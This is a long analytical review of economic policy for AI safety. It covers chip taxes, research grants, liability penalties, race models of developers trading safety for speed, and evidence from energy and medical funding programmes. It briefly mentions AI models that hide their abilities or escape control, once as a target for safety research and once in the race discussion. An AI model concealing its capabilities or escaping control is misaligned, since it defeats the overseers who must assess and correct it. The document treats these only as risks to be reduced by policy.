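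The timetable for climate policy doesn't transfer to AI. Donald (2023) studies a carbon price combined with a clean-innovation subsidy in American transport and electricity, and finds that getting halfway through the transition can take 121 years. AI policy may have only a few years, so a low penalty that rises over decades would come too late to help. A government also can't measure AI risk in tonnes, as it can carbon. The case for early research funding and for using both tools still holds despite these differences, but the 40-fold tax and the 1.9 percent loss are estimates about energy.

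### Recent economics of AI safety

Economists don't seem to have applied the 2012 theory directly to AI safety yet, but several have modelled related questions. Gan asks whether a regulator should get more computing time for safety research from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which then slows down.

In Gan's main scenario, shifting computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The best rule tested that also slowed capability research lowered the risk by less than one further percentage point, so adding a second tool doesn't always help much. But the 75 percent starting risk is an assumption, and the result depends on how companies use their chips. Once capability research takes more than about 64 percent of computing power, slowing it becomes the cheaper way to free up computing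 power for safety research. Gan cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers.

Other work shows why each tool needs a precise target. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that giving firms more resources always brings powerful AI sooner and can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the size of the market. A subsidy that a developer can spend freely is one such resource.

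*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a charge on new AI capacity in an economy with two sectors, which can differ in how dangerous it is when AI systems divert capacity from its intended use. If diversion is ten times as dangerous in one sector as in the other, a small expansion of the more dangerous sector can reduce total diversion and still make a disaster more likely. A charge could therefore seem successful when judged by total diversion, yet increase the danger.

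### Paying for research with the penalty

In that model, the government returns the money from the charge to households. The economist Charles Jones has instead suggested that a tax on GPUs, the chips that companies use to train and run AI, could fund safety research, according to Stanford GSB (2026). Similarly, the think tank ITIF (2018) argues that cutting emissions might cost nothing if governments used carbon-tax revenue to fund tax incentives for innovation and investment.

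Suppose companies buy $500 billion of AI chips a year. A 1 percent tax would raise about $5 billion, which is more than Fox's proposed $3.6 billion fund and over 12 times his estimate of alignment spending in early 2025. A tax that small would hardly slow the companies down, so nearly all the benefit would come from the research it funded. If chip purchases doubled, the fund would double too, without another vote.

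The tax would raise less than Jones (2025) thinks governments could justify spending. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* starts from how much people pay to avoid small risks of death, which makes avoiding a 1 percent chance of dying worth about $100,000 a person. In most of the scenarios Jones models, this justifies spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on AI risk, even if future generations are given no weight. For the 11 countries in Fox's plan, 1 percent of GDP would be $600 billion, more than the entire chip bill in the example. The result depends on how much risk the spending removes, which nobody has measured, and safety research has too few trained people to use such a sum soon.

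Fines are a worse source of money for safety research than a chip tax, because researchers need salaries every year and fines that deter violations raise almost nothing. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's proposal to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers has the same weakness. A guaranteed minimum of funding from general taxation would keep the research going in years when nobody broke the rules.

Even a steady tax has drawbacks as a source of research money. Legislators may cut the safety budget they would otherwise have approved, leaving researchers no better off. The researchers would also depend on chip sales, which is awkward if they conclude that companies should buy fewer chips. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may treat a tax as a licence to go on doing harm, especially when the harm is irreversible. A developer whose taxes pay for safety research could claim even more easily that it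 has done its share. Faivre and Cen recommend pairing taxes with other policies that address problems that a price can't solve.

### Funding first, mandates later

Research money can also prepare the way for a legal standard. With AI agents that leak private data, a government could proceed like this:

1. It pays several university teams to find ways of catching leaks, and to measure how much each method slows an agent down.
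2. Independent testers try the methods on several companies' models and publish the results, including the failures.
3. A regulator sets a limit, such as one leak in 10,000 test tasks, and lets companies choose how to meet it.
4. A year later, companies start paying a penalty for every agent they sell that exceeds the limit.

This avoids the main danger of technology forcing, that the government may demand something impossible. Setting a limit instead of requiring one method also leaves companies a reason to look for cheaper ways to meet it. The universities are important here because a developer that knows its discovery will lead to a new legal requirement has a reason not to make it, or to keep it secret.

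Lemoine finds that a requirement to use renewable energy can start a transition by itself, but only if it is large enough. A leak limit that applied only to a few government contractors might likewise create a market too small to give anyone a reason to improve the technique.

The four steps could easily take four or five years, and Wiblin thinks companies could automate AI research as soon as 2027. Where a method already exists, as it does for detecting AI-generated abuse imagery, the regulator could begin at the third step. Even where research has to come first, the energy models support introducing a penalty immediately, because the best carbon tax in those models starts right away at a low rate. A government could charge for things it can already check, such as poor protection against theft, while researchers work on the rest.

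### If the subsidy becomes the whole policy

The main political worry about a combined policy is that legislators will pass only the popular half, the subsidies. American energy policy gives this worry some support. From 1975 to 2004, the federal government paid for 49 percent of research at the clean-energy firms in *Transition to Clean Technology*, compared with 11 percent at the dirty ones. The 2016 federal budget included about $6.4 billion for clean-energy research, according to MIT News, but the country still had no national carbon tax. The table shows a near-total loss for research subsidies without a carbon tax, and adding a moderate tax would have cut the loss to 1.2 percent.

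Subsidies for using clean technology can increase the harm they are meant to reduce. Casey, Jeon and Traeger find that, under standard assumptions, subsidies for producing clean energy raise emissions if there is no tax on dirty energy. Arbel's credit for customers of certified AI carries a similar risk.

Supporters of rewards can answer that the research money didn't prevent a carbon tax, and that if Congress hadn't funded the research, it might not have passed a tax either. Research can also weaken opposition to a later penalty. In the earlier example of a safety check that slows agents down, each developer lost $8 million of business once every rival had to adopt the check, and saved $5 million in complaints. If public research made the check faster and halved the lost business to $4 million, each developer would come out $1 million ahead and have little reason to lobby against the law.

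That answer is more convincing if one law contains both the reward and the penalty. A grant programme could include the date on which a penalty begins, so that Congress would have to vote to stop the penalty rather than to start it. *Transition to Clean Technology* assumes that a government keeps its promise to raise the tax later, but Congress can repeal a penalty before it takes effect, and developers that expect this will prepare less. A chip tax that funds research grants is harder to repeal, because repealing it would also take money from every university that receives a grant.

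## What models of an AI race predict

A company in an AI race has to consider its rivals when deciding how much to spend on safety, because time spent on safety may let one of them finish first. A grant that makes one company more careful could make another more reckless. A company could gain more from a fine than it loses if the fine also stops its rivals from neglecting safety. Researchers have built mathematical models of these effects, and two of the models are directly relevant to the choice between rewards and penalties.

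### Safe and unsafe teams

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards and punishments in a model of a technology race. Two teams compete for a prize, B, such as control of a new market. Each round, a team can work safely and move forward one step at a small cost, or work unsafely and move forward s steps at no cost. A safe team needs about W rounds to finish. The first team to finish takes the prize, and teams that finish together split it. A team that wins by working unsafely has a probability p_r of suffering a disaster, which destroys everything it has gained.

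The teams also earn small sums from products along the way. In the main calculations the prize is worth 100 a round and those sums only 4, so they barely affect the result. If we ignore them and assume that unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, each team's average gain per round, in units of B/W, looks like this:

| | Against a safe team | Against an unsafe team |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | 0.5 | 0 |
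| Unsafe team | 1.5 × (1 − p_r) | 0.75 × (1 − p_r) |

An unsafe team always beats a safe one. It also finishes in two-thirds of the time a safe team takes, so the prize is worth 1.5 per round instead of 1.

Unsafe work is best for both teams if two unsafe teams gain more than two safe ones:

0.75 × (1 − p_r) > 0.5, so p_r < 0.33

What teams actually do is another matter. Han and colleagues assume a large population of teams that copy whoever is doing better and occasionally try something new. In such a population, the strategy whose row in the table has the higher total spreads more easily. The safe row adds up to 0.5 and the unsafe row to 2.25 × (1 − p_r), so safe work spreads only if:

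2.25 × (1 − p_r) < 0.5, so p_r > 0.78

For any speed s, the two boundaries are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). They divide the possible risks into three regions.

| Chance of disaster | Best for the teams | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe work | Unsafe work |
| Above 0.78 | Safe work | Safe work |

Suppose the chance of disaster is 0.6. Two safe teams gain 0.5 each and two unsafe teams gain 0.3 each, so both teams would prefer a safe race. But if one team switches to unsafe work while its rival stays safe, the unsafe team gains 0.6 and the safe team gains nothing.

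Above a risk of 0.67, no team gains by abandoning safety while its rival stays safe. Unsafe work still spreads until the risk reaches 0.78, because a team loses so much by being the only safe one. Between those two values, good evidence that rivals are working safely might be enough to keep every team working safely, but at lower risks it wouldn't be. Han and colleagues also tried a team that starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move. This made no difference, because an unsafe rival is already ahead by the time such a team responds.

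Safety research can make safe work faster, but in this model that can widen the middle region. If research cut the speed advantage of unsafe work from 1.5 to 1.2, the boundaries would move to 0.17 and 0.72. The region would widen because safe work would be worth choosing at lower risks, while even a small lead would still win the entire prize. The conflict disappears only when safe work is at least as fast as unsafe work. Reducing the safety tax a little may therefore not get a technique adopted in a winner-takes-all race, although few real markets give everything to whoever is slightly ahead.

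### Punishing and rewarding rivals

The incentives in this model come from other teams. A punisher works safely and slows down any rival that worked unsafely in the previous round, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it. A rewarder works safely and speeds up a safe rival, perhaps by sharing knowledge or staff. Both lose some of their own speed. Jensen and two co-authors later described the model as one of government taxes and subsidies, but it includes no government, and a reward slows down the competitor that gives it instead of using taxpayers' money as a grant would.

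If a punisher stops an unsafe rival completely but has to stop too, neither team finishes, so the unsafe team gains nothing from the match. The unsafe row of the table then adds up to only 0.75 × (1 − p_r), and punishers spread more easily whenever the risk is above 0.33, which includes the whole middle region. With weaker punishments, they have this advantage in only part of that region. The figures below assume a race of 100 steps in which the punisher loses as much speed as it takes away from its rival.

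| Share of the unsafe team's speed removed | Risk above which punishers beat unsafe teams |
|---|---|
| None | 0.78 |
| Half | 0.67 |
| Three-quarters | 0.56 |
| All | 0.33 |

It is surprising that such a wasteful punishment works, because in most models of cooperation, punishment has to hurt the offender much more than the punisher. It works in a race because speed decides who gets the prize. For the same reason, a penalty has to slow the team down or put the prize at risk, and small fines do little. When Han and colleagues added a chance that an unsafe team would get caught and lose everything it had earned in that round, their results didn't change.

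Suppose a rewarder adds 3.0 to a safe partner's speed and lowers its own by 1.5. Two rewarders each move at 1 + 3 − 1.5 = 2.5 steps a round and gain 1.25 each, instead of 0.5. Rewarders then spread more easily than unsafe teams if 2.25 × (1 − p_r) < 1.25, so the risk p_r must be above about 0.44. If rewarding slowed the giver by as much as it sped up the partner, the threshold would stay at 0.78.

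This reward is so large that it quadruples the partner's speed, and a team that gave it and got nothing in return would go backwards. Safe teams that accept rewards but never give any do better than those that give them (rewarders), so rewarders stay rare. Rewarders still help, because they displace unsafe teams before the safe teams that give no rewards displace the rewarders.

In the middle region, punishment usually suppresses unsafe work at least as well as rewards do. The exception is a reward that has a high cost but a much larger effect, like the one in the example, which left less unsafe work than the equivalent punishment at a risk of 0.75. When the risk is below 0.33, low-cost, powerful punishment suppresses unsafe work that would have left the teams better off. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, and rewards don't cause it. They conclude that rewards are the safer choice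 while the size of the risk is unknown, and that punishment may be stronger if the risk is clearly high from the start.

That advice is hard to apply to AI, because a disaster in the model hurts only the team that took the risk. If outsiders also lost 0.5 in the units of the table, unsafe work would be worth 0.75 × (1 − p_r) − 0.5 × p_r per team, and it would be best overall only if the risk, p_r, were below 0.2. If outsiders lost 25, the limit would be about 1 percent. Punishment therefore suppresses useful work over a smaller range of risks when a disaster could harm more people.

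The model also fits the AI industry only loosely. It has 100 teams that copy successful ones, while the real race has a handful of frontier developers that plan ahead. The model also assumes that safe methods already exist, so it covers how to get teams to adopt them but not how to discover them.

### Cheaper computing

Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager let developers choose how much safety to produce. Each developer in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety, according to two equations:

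performance = B × (computing used for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing used for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

B and A measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work (B no longer stands for the prize), and β and α measure how quickly extra computing improves the results. The exponent θ represents the safety tax, which is how much harder safety becomes as a system gets more capable. The safety figure is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance.

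In the model, better performance raises a developer's chance of winning a prize of fixed size, and a disaster harms every developer. The three researchers used a computer to find the spending levels at which no developer would want to change its plans.

When the developers are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β. If a developer uses four times as much computing for both purposes, its safety odds are multiplied by 4^(α − θβ), which is less than 1 in this case. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1.

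| θ | Effect on the odds of a safe outcome | A 10 percent risk of disaster becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Multiplied by 1.41 | 7.3 percent |
| 1 | No change | 10 percent |
| 1.5 | Multiplied by 0.71 | 13.6 percent |

At θ = 1.5, a developer that used four times as much computing for performance would need eight times as much for safety to keep the risk at 10 percent.

This calculation scales both uses by the same amount. In the full model, developers also change how they divide their computing and respond to each other, so the sizes of the effects differ. But solving the full model by computer gives the same dividing line.

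Free computing time with no conditions could therefore make AI either safer or more dangerous, and nobody has measured θ well enough to know which. The three researchers assume that safety improves with computing in roughly the way performance does, but admit that there is far less evidence for this. By the same rule, even a flat tax on chips can reduce the risk if θ is high, because it holds back performance more than it holds back safety. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain summary of the research, describes this as another argument for slowing down.

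### Helping one developer

A government could offer the cheap computing to only one company. A large enough discount makes disaster very unlikely, because the other companies can no longer compete and the favoured one can stop worrying about performance. The government would in effect be paying for a monopoly. The prediction also assumes that performance matters only for winning. A company that wanted powerful AI sooner for its own sake might spend the extra computing on performance.

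Smaller discounts can backfire, because if one company gets slightly ahead, its rival may cut corners to catch up, and the favoured company may not become careful enough to make up for this. When θ is fairly high, helping the company that is better at producing performance tends to be safer than helping the one that lags behind, since it eases the pressure on the leader without making the race closer. When θ is very high, helping neither is safer still. When θ is low and any of the companies could cause a disaster, it is better to help the one that lags behind, because a wider gap would push it to neglect safety.

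Whether a government should help the more safety-conscious company depends on why that company is more safety-conscious and on who could cause a disaster.

- If one company thinks safety is difficult and its rival thinks it is trivially easy, helping the first is better, provided that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. A small difference isn't enough.
- If the companies differ in how much a disaster would cost them, helping the one with less to lose is often better. That company is the more likely to cut corners under pressure, and a lead relieves the pressure. The cautious company will take fewer risks to catch up.

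Jensen and two co-authors solved the model for many combinations of parameter values and checked that each claim held. This isn't a proof, so exceptions may exist between the values they tried. Every company in the model wants to win, so a company that cared only about safety would behave differently.

To base policy on this, a government would need to know how θ compares with α/β, which company is ahead and why each is cautious. Few officials could answer any of these questions with confidence. It would be easier to make the money depend on how the company uses it.

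### Subsidies with conditions

The same three researchers compared ways of doing this in *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of a later paper that they offer to send on request. They considered three policies:

- a discount on computing and other inputs, but only for safety research;
- a conditional subsidy, which covers all of a developer's spending if an auditor certifies that its plans will meet a set level of safety;
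- a penalty for any developer that fails to meet that level.

All of these generally improve safety more than a discount that developers can use as they like. The conditional subsidy and the penalty can produce significantly more safety than the discount on safety research, and cost significantly less.

An invented example shows one likely reason. A developer with a budget of $100 million spends $90 million on performance research and $10 million on safety research. If the government paid half the cost of safety research, the developer could do $20 million of it for the same $10 million. But in a close race, it might well keep doing $10 million of safety research, pay only $5 million for it, and move the other $5 million to performance research.

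Suppose the government takes 10 percent off all the developer's costs if it does at least $20 million of safety research. The developer's $100 million then buys $111 million of research, with $20 million going to safety and $91 million to performance. Safety research doubles, the developer gives up no performance, and the government pays $11 million. With a penalty, the government pays nothing, and the developer moves $10 million from performance to safety as long as that costs it less than the fine would.

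Developers might support the penalty. Each developer in a race may be willing to work safely if the others do, but may fear that one of them will cheat. A penalty large enough to make cheating unprofitable removes that fear, so a developer could prefer a heavy fine to a light one.

A conditional subsidy also differs from picking a company with a good reputation, because the company has to meet the safety level after it receives the money and so can't use it to race ahead and become less careful. Any developer can qualify, which reduces the danger that those left out will become reckless. This makes the conditional subsidy the most promising kind of reward in these models. However, a developer gains nothing by exceeding the required level. The scheme also fails if the auditor can't tell whether a system is safe, a problem it shares with Arbel's certificate for AI products.

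Regulators need incentives too. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a market in which regulators oversee AI companies, and compares two ways for a government to pay the regulators. It could pay a bounty for each unsafe company a regulator catches, or pay in advance and take the money back if the regulator misses one. In this model, the second method improves safety. If every company became safe, regulators paid by bounty would earn no bounties and would have little reason to keep paying skilled inspectors. Payment in advance avoids this problem, but someone else has to find the unsafe companies that the regulator missed.

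### Racing faster because research succeeds

Safety research can affect how fast developers race. Gan models three racing labs that start with half their computing in capability research and 5 percent in safety research. In this model, the most dangerous stage of development lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If safety research becomes more productive, as a good grant programme should make it, each lab finds it less dangerous to speed up.

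| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs keep the same pace | Risk after they speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 75 percent | 75 percent |
| 1.25 times | 63 percent | 66 percent |
| 1.5 times | 51 percent | 59 percent |
| 2 times | 32 percent | 44 percent |

The labs cancel out about a quarter to a third of the benefit. The research is still well worth having, but a funder who ignored the race would overestimate its benefit.

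Making labs do more safety research has a similar side effect. If a rule raised every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would raise their capability share from 50 to 75 percent and leave nothing for customers. The risk would fall to 53.6 percent. If a second rule set the pace of capability research at the level best for the labs as a group, the risk would fall to 4.1 percent. But the limit on pace accounts for most of that reduction, since it cuts the risk to 5.8 percent even if the safety share stays at 5 percent. The limit would also stretch the 18 months to almost six years. If the labs could accept no more than a year's delay, it would lower the risk only to 47 percent.

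Gan doesn't model a tax, but some of the results allow a rough estimate of its effect. In the main scenario, the commercial prize for leading the industry is worth three times as much as the rest of each lab's business. If the two are worth the same, labs cut capability research from 50 percent of their computing to about 8 percent, and the risk falls to 49 percent. A tax that took two-thirds of the prize would have the same effect. So would an agreement to share the gains from winning, which Askell and colleagues mentioned in 2019. A reward that made the prize three times larger, such as a huge government contract for the industry leader, would raise the risk to 81 percent.

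A subsidy that brought a fourth lab into the race would also raise the risk to 81 percent. Cropper and Oates worried about subsidies drawing new firms into polluting industries. The same problem could arise in AI, although few subsidies would be large enough to bring in another lab.

These figures describe an invented scenario, and the directions of the effects are more believable than their sizes. The starting risk of 75 percent comes from a worked example by a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of competition so that the labs would put half their computing into capability research. With a starting risk of 25 percent, labs still race faster than they would under a common rule, but the rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Labs in the model also can't choose their safety share, which most subsidies and fines are mainly meant to change. The model also leaves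 out foreign labs that wouldn't pay the tax.

### Penalties and voluntary restraint

The developers in Han and colleagues' model race because winning is worth the risk to them. In two newer models, developers may race even when they expect a loss from it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical market size, firms compete to build human-level AI although reaching it has a negative expected value, and that the effect of extra resources on the risk reverses at the same size. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can despite expecting a loss, because each fears what will happen if another wins.

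An ordinary safety subsidy would be unlikely to work in that region, since the companies are already ignoring a much larger financial reason to stop. But *Strategic Preemption* finds that well-designed liability can still deter a developer from releasing an unsafe system, because the system might cause serious but survivable harm that the developer would have to pay for. The same alignment failure could cause either that harm or the end of humanity, so a developer that tries to avoid the lawsuit also reduces the larger danger. Weil's plan to charge for near misses also depends on this link between survivable harm and catastrophe.

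Penalties might also help companies slow down voluntarily. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two profit-maximizing firms would slow down without government intervention. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, regardless of what the firms do. The leading firm develops AI until it is a certain distance ahead of safety knowledge, then pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. If the firms are level, both pause, unless they are already too far beyond what is safe, in which case they race.

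Firms can sustain such restraint more easily if liability makes them count some of the harm to society as their own loss. A modest penalty might therefore achieve more than its size suggests, if it gets the firms to take turns instead of racing. Timing matters too, since companies already far beyond what is safe have less reason to stop. Gan also notes that firms find it harder to pace themselves if they can hide how capable their models are.

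### When competition improves safety

Competition doesn't reduce safety in every model. Tsoy finds that companies that build products on someone else's AI model generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a safer product takes business from rivals. Tsoy's model covers everyday failures, for which the company that deploys the AI is fined or loses reputation. The race models cover disasters and a large prize for finishing first. A company could be in both situations at once, competing to make its chatbot more polite while neglecting the danger that its next model will escape control.

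Tsoy finds that combining a charge and a subsidy can be useful even for everyday failures. When a supplier negotiates fees separately with each client, it can end up doing less safety training than its clients would collectively pay for. A regulator could therefore subsidize the training and recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

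## What grants and penalties have produced in other industries

Economists have measured whether grants, tax credits and penalties lead to inventions, mostly in energy, medicine and cars. The main difficulty is that firms that win grants would often have done well without them. Many of the best studies address this by comparing applicants just above and just below a funding cut-off. If a funder pays the top two applicants in a competition, the second and third were probably about equally good, so a later difference between them is likely to come from the money.

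Most of these studies count patents. A patent shows that somebody invented something and thought it worth protecting, but not that anyone uses it. Researchers often give more weight to patents that later inventors cite, which helps filter out trivial ones.

### Small grants to energy firms

The US Department of Energy runs a grant programme for firms with fewer than 500 employees. In 2013 a firm could win up to $150,000 for nine months of work to show that an idea was practical, and then apply for up to $1 million to develop it. Officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many will win, because a separate office decides that. On average, about 11 firms compete and fewer than two win grants.

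Howell (2017), *Financing Innovation*, used these rankings and found that a first grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier draft, Howell (2014), *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, put the chance at 19 percent with a grant and 10 percent without one. More than two-thirds of the effect appeared within two years. Howell (2019), *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, a report for the department, covers more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013. It found that the first grant increased a firm's citation-weighted patents by about 250 percent. Young firms gained most, and each grant a firm had already won reduced the effect by 20 percent.

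The $1 million grant was much worse value than the small grant. It doubled a firm's citation-weighted patents but cost nearly seven times as much and had no measurable effect on venture capital. The estimated effect on patents may also be too high, because too few firms applied for the larger grant to allow a comparison around the cut-off. In 2012 the department spent $38 million on 257 small grants and $112 million on 111 large ones. Brown and Howell (2018), in *The Effect of DOE SBIR Grants on Firm Outcomes*, calculate that moving all the money to small grants would have paid for about 750 more firms and increased the programme's effect on patents 2.5 times. This assumes the additional firms would have been about as good as those that narrowly won grants.

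The small grants seem to work because they pay for a prototype. Oscilla Power, a Seattle firm that makes electricity from ocean waves, won its first grant in May 2011 and raised $1.6 million from investors that November. Its chief executive credited the tests the grant paid for, not the government's approval. A firm's rank didn't predict how well it later did, which supports his explanation. Santoleri et al. report something similar for a European Union programme, where firms that received a "quality stamp" but no money did not improve. This weakens the case for Arbel's proposed safety medal, although a medal is meant to impress customers and the public as well as investors.

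Small independent groups that work on AI safety resemble these firms in many ways. One percent of Fox's proposed $3.6 billion fund would pay for 240 grants of $150,000. If expert reviewers can't tell which projects will succeed, it makes sense to fund many of them. But an energy firm with a working prototype can raise the rest of the money it needs from investors. A group that invents a safety technique that protects only outsiders may have nothing to sell, so the funder would have to keep paying or find a developer to take over. A $150,000 grant also won't buy much time on the chips needed to study the largest models.

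Howell doesn't observe how firms spent the money or whether their patents came from the funded projects. Researchers disagree about how much other firms benefit. Howell's 2014 draft suggests that knowledge spillovers were limited, while Cohen et al. (2026) write that the department's awards can stimulate complementary inventions elsewhere. An older study of the same federal scheme, using 1980s data, found that the grants displaced private money.

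### Letting applicants choose the problem

The US Air Force has run two kinds of competition that offer a useful comparison for a field where nobody can specify exactly what to invent. In its conventional competitions, it asked for specific technologies, such as an electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. After 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need.

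NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, in which Howell summarizes this research, reports that winning an open competition made the military more likely to adopt a firm's technology and increased the firm's venture capital and patenting. Winning a conventional competition had no measurable effect on any of these. Part of the difference arose because open competitions attracted younger firms that had seldom worked for the military. But open awards were also more effective among firms that had applied to both kinds of competition, and conventional awards were more effective when their topics were less specific.

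A funder of AI safety research could therefore describe a broad problem, such as finding out when a model is hiding its abilities, and let researchers propose the method. The Air Force could recognize a useful proposal because it would use the result itself, an advantage that a safety funder might lack. A charity or research council would need AI developers, or people who test their models, to help it judge proposals.

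### Medical research and company patents

Howell counted patents by the firms that received the energy grants, but much safety funding goes to universities, and its value depends on whether companies use what the universities learn. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) tested this with 153,076 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of health research.

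The NIH funds the highest-ranked applications for each disease until the money runs out. Near the cutoff, luck helps determine which branch of cancer research gets an extra grant. Azoulay and colleagues looked at the 25 applications on each side of the cutoff, identified the research areas that had received more than their expected share, and counted the patents companies later filed in those areas.

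An extra $10 million in public grants led to about 2.7 more company patents. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent range from roughly zero to 5.4, but other methods in the study gave similar or slightly higher figures. The grants didn't seem to reduce the total number of company patents by replacing research that companies would have done themselves. Half of the additional patents were for a different disease from the one the grant targeted.

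That last result is a reason not to define AI safety research too narrowly. Work on understanding how a model reaches its answers might help someone else catch data leaks. In AI, though, the unexpected use might be building a more capable model, which a safety funder may not want to pay for.

The delays are a bigger problem. Ten years after they were awarded, only 20 percent of grants from 1980 to 1985 had produced research cited by a patent. For grants from the early 1990s, the share was on course to reach almost 40 percent. Twenty years after an award, fewer than 5 percent of grants had produced research cited by a patent for an approved drug. The delays should be much shorter in AI, because researchers can publish a method as software and have others try it the same week, without clinical trials. But if even a few years is too long, a funder should put more of its money into work that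 is already close to use.

It also matters who pays the universities. In another study that Howell summarizes, researchers at 22 universities published less after losing federal money, especially basic and highly cited work. Their chance of appearing on a patent doubled, and their chance of starting a technology company fell by nearly half. This was partly because private firms replaced some of the federal money and more often claimed the results for themselves. If AI developers pay for most academic safety research, their rivals may be able to use less of it.

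### A tax break for British firms

In August 2008 the United Kingdom made more companies eligible for the generous version of its research tax relief by raising the limit on a company's assets from €43 million to €86 million. Companies that qualified could deduct an extra 75 percent of their research spending from taxable profits, against 30 percent for larger ones, and could claim cash if they made a loss. *Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2020) compared companies just below the new limit with companies just above it, using their assets from 2007, before most companies would have had reason to adjust their size.

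Research spending more than doubled among the companies below the limit, and their patents rose by about 60 percent. These effects lasted up to seven years. Companies working on similar technologies also produced more inventions, especially in small fields. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues estimate that each pound of tax relief led to about two pounds of private research spending between 2006 and 2011.

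The rise in patents shows that the companies weren't just relabelling other spending as research. (A Chinese study cited in the paper found that relabelling made up about 30 percent of the apparent increase in China.) But the researchers think the effects were so large because smaller companies struggle to borrow for research, and the response was strongest in industries where finance was hard to get. A company that can raise billions doesn't have that problem. So the British evidence supports a refundable credit for AI safety startups more than it supports ARI's 25 percent credit, if most of the money from ARI's credit goes to frontier developers.

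Many US states also give a tax credit to people who invest in young companies. These credits increased the number of such investments by about 18 percent, but they didn't lead to more high-technology firms or more jobs. Some of the money went to deals that would have happened anyway, including investments by the owners' families. Professional investors mostly ignored the credit. One told Howell and her co-authors, "I'm more focused on the big win than offsetting a loss." Executives who expect their next AI model to earn tens of billions of dollars might feel the same about a small discount on safety research.

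### When the money runs out of people

A grant to one firm can look more successful than it is if the firm hires its scientists from competitors. Hiring from a losing applicant raises the winner's research and lowers the loser's, so the difference between them grows even if the number of scientists in the country stays the same. Howell checked for harm to losing applicants and found none, but a programme to expand a whole field could still run short of people.

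Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists changes slowly, so extra funding can partly go to higher pay rather than more research. Using US pay data, Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that scientists' pay rose significantly when the government spent more, especially in fields related to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concludes that conventional estimates of how well research funding works may be 30 to 50 percent too high.

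Suppose AI safety groups employ 100 researchers at $500,000 each, a total of $50 million. A donor adds $25 million, and competition for staff pushes the average cost up to $625,000. The groups can now employ 120 researchers, only 20 percent more than before, for 50 percent more money.

Higher pay also affects employers that receive no grant. Postrel's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* quotes Goolsbee's example of computer manufacturers that have to pay electrical engineers more because the government is hiring them. Goolsbee treats this as a drawback because it reduces private invention. In AI, higher pay could be partly a benefit if it slowed capability research, but it would be purely a loss if one safety group took staff from another.

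The energy grants suggest that less of the money goes to raising wages when a programme is small. Firms that won a first grant had about 19 percent more employees than they would have had otherwise and paid about 11 percent higher wages, so roughly two-thirds of their payroll growth came from having more people. But those firms hired from the whole American labour market, and after a tenfold increase in alignment funding, employers would have to hire from a much smaller group.

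One answer is to pay for training. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, argues that the American government made a mistake by subsidizing companies' demand for scientists without considering whether universities would train enough of them. Dugoua (2025), in *How Does Government Funding Fuel Scientists?*, suggests that policies that increase the number of researchers may be the most direct way to increase innovation. But a PhD usually takes four years or more, so training new students won't help much if dangerous AI systems arrive in two years.

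#### Persuading scientists to change subject

Recruiting existing scientists would be faster. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measured the cost of this by studying NIH calls for research on particular topics. Scientists mostly applied to calls that were close to what they already did, and persuading them to change even slightly took a lot of money. The 2018 version of the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the price of a "qualitatively small" change at four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

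Directing research may still be worthwhile. Myers also found that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants may have been productive enough to more than make up for the extra cost. Funders could also try to make it cheaper for scientists to change topics. In *Scientist-led or mission-oriented?* (Myers, 2019), he writes that he knows of no grant intended simply to let a scientist change a laboratory's focus. Funders nearly always expect new results. A grant that covered a machine-learning professor's salary for a year to learn about safety, with no papers due, would be unusual and possibly good.

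More recent evidence is encouraging. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared scientists who won clean-energy grants with similar scientists who didn't. After the award, the winners' publications moved closer to the subject of the grant. Grants from ARPA-E, a US energy agency that deliberately looks for newcomers, produced the largest shift, and general calls from the National Science Foundation produced a smaller one. The study matched scientists on their past work, which is weaker evidence than comparing applicants just above and below a funding cut-off, because the winners may already have been planning to change direction.

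Moving into AI safety may be easier than moving between medical subjects. Safety and capability researchers often use the same models, programming tools and mathematics, so someone who trains language models doesn't have to start again. But frontier developers pay far more than universities do, so a grant has to compete with those salaries as well as with a scientist's habits.

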